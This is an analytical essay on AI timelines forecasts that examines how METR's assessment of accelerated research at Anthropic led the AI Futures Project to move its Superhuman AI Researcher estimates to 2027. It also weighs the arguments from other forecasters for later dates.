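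These forecasts are hard to assess. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled compared with 2024 and most of 2025, a period when progress on the ECI was already about twice as fast as in the years before. If index points rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes, Anthropic may now be moving about four times as fast as AI did before 2024. It would have to sustain this pace for two years to meet the survey's definition, and the index covers only the last part of the survey's baseline. Still, the event now looks much more likely than the one chance in twelve that the superforecasters gave it.

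### From late 2029 to 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, a superhuman coder, which is a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, arrives in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave median arrival dates from 2027 to 2033, depending on the method and the forecaster. One method was to predict when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then add the time needed to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work. Lifland's medians for these gaps included 18 months for longer tasks, six months for working without outside feedback and three months for large codebases.

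Lifland and Jurkovic later found that their code had not subtracted 1 before extrapolating AI's contribution to the pace of progress. In their example, an acceleration that should have been 1.87 came out as 3.06. Across the whole model, the mistake made the median about nine months too early.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, in large part because the group expected less acceleration from AI before that point. The timing was unlucky, because METR has since dated the faster pace at Anthropic to October 2025, two months earlier, although AI may not have been the main cause at first.

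| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help expected from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
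| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April revision. METR had updated its tasks, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and not because of any new measurement of what the job requires. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

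In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast left about four years to prepare for the Automated Coder. Eight months later it left only 15 months, because he had also revised the date to be about two years sooner.

The change in November was larger still. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that they all now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

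### Forecasts against events

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. This fits METR's estimates, since 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given a probability of under 4% to an acceleration that large by November.

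Their broader scenario, AI 2027, did better. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. By August the group's range was 70% to 90%. Some predictions were entirely wrong, such as that China would bring its AI projects together under the state by mid-2026.

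The August grading put AI's uplift to research much further behind schedule than the other measures, but in November Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. AI can't have changed that much in three months, so the difference came mostly from new information. METR had been given a view of one company's internal work, which the forecasters had not. Before that, they had estimated the most important input to their model from surveys, trials and private guesses.

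Other forecasters also usually underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with outcomes and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Most of the forecasters he looked at expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted a score of 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, for 2030, but the best model scored 94% in September 2026.

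For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers, all of whom expected engineering to drive automation over the next five years. Only two thought that AI agents could run experiments from a plain-language description by 2029. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this by 2026. The researchers were right about which work AI would take over first, but most expected automation to come later than it did.

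Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were only a little too early. One of their boldest forecasts, recounted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, will soon be tested. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

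Forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would pass benchmarks and earn revenue, but Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. So their errors on benchmarks and revenue don't mean that they also expect full automation too late. Some of the obstacles that have limited AI's effect on the economy, such as tasks that are hard to specify, may also slow the automation of a company's research.

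### The methods behind the 2027 dates

In November, Lifland and colleagues used six methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
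| Use a simple model of the feedback loop by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method is the most informative about the disagreement because it assumes only that progress continues at the pace METR estimates for the past year, with no further acceleration. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Davidson's model, by contrast, assumes that AI can keep speeding up its own development without more chips, so it isn't evidence that this will happen.

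The last method runs the full model many times with different inputs and keeps only the simulated histories in which AI has sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Fewer than 4% of the histories qualify even in the most aggressive version, so the new date comes from unusual cases. In the typical history that qualifies, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because that ruled out the histories with the steepest recent growth.

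A result to which a model gave less than a 4% chance may also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered this and looked for errors, but reached no firm conclusion. If the model's structure is at fault, keeping only the runs that match one number doesn't fix it.

### How much rests on METR's assessment

Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced the new dates most. Most of the six methods depend on it in some way. The filtered model uses its estimate directly, and the first and fourth methods rely on the faster progress it reports. The reported uplift presumably comes from the Slack polls of Anthropic's staff that METR described. Anthropic's automation index is separate from the assessment but comes from the same company. The six methods' similar answers are therefore much weaker evidence than similar answers from six independent methods would be.

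The forecasters also had to take AI's share of the acceleration largely on trust because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted the reasons for that estimate. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, which METR said wouldn't be surprising, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.24. That is barely more than the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues used for May, so the forecasters would have had little reason to move their dates.

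How far a forecaster should update also depends on how much she trusted the old model. Suppose she thinks METR would report a doubled pace 80% of the time if AI had really sped up progress 1.7 times, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. If she had fully believed the model's 4% chance of such a speed-up, she should raise her estimate to only 25% after reading the assessment. If she had trusted the model less and started at 20%, she should now be at 67%. The AI Futures Project's large revision makes sense mainly if its members already doubted their model, which they had good reason to do.

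### The case for later dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then decided that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. He notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. If experiment compute were twice its trend level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

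This would explain about a quarter of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Tadepalli thinks the real share is larger, and that experiment compute mattered about as much as AI. The two are hard to separate, since Anthropic may have moved the chips because AI had made its researchers faster. But the distinction matters for extrapolation, because the part of the acceleration that comes from moving chips from other uses to experiments would stop growing once the company had no more chips to move.

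Tadepalli also doubts the 12-fold uplift in the Slack polls. By his calculation, even a sevenfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3-fold, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

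Asking people about giving something up is probably better than asking them to estimate a multiple, because they have to consider what they would lose. But OpenAI's question compared new models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. It also concerns a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was higher than 1.3, though not by much.

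His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, even though its measurements of research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the company with the best internal models should be widening its lead. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a company can catch up by copying ideas or spending more, and Anthropic's unreleased models may still be well ahead.

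The evidence from real work also favours later dates. Naam calculates that models in the original AI 2027 scenario complete tasks more than 110 times as long as those real models complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google. Even if task lengths on real work doubled every 3.6 months, closing this gap would take about two years. But the scenario underestimated revenue. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. AI has turned out to need less independence to be useful than the scenario assumed, so revenue may be a poor guide to when people become unnecessary.

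The final step to superintelligence has the least support. Tadepalli stresses that METR's evidence concerns AI research, whereas a Top-Expert-Dominating AI needs to match experts in every field. Work outside AI companies may require data that nobody has collected and judgements that are hard to grade. Anyone who expected such obstacles before November will find no reason in METR's assessment to stop expecting them.

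In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two camps. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the default. But he thinks most of these people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

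Events may not clearly show whether the forecasts were right. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic has already postponed one training run and wants laws that would slow everyone. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters can reasonably point to any such slowdown, and nobody will know exactly how many months of delay it caused.
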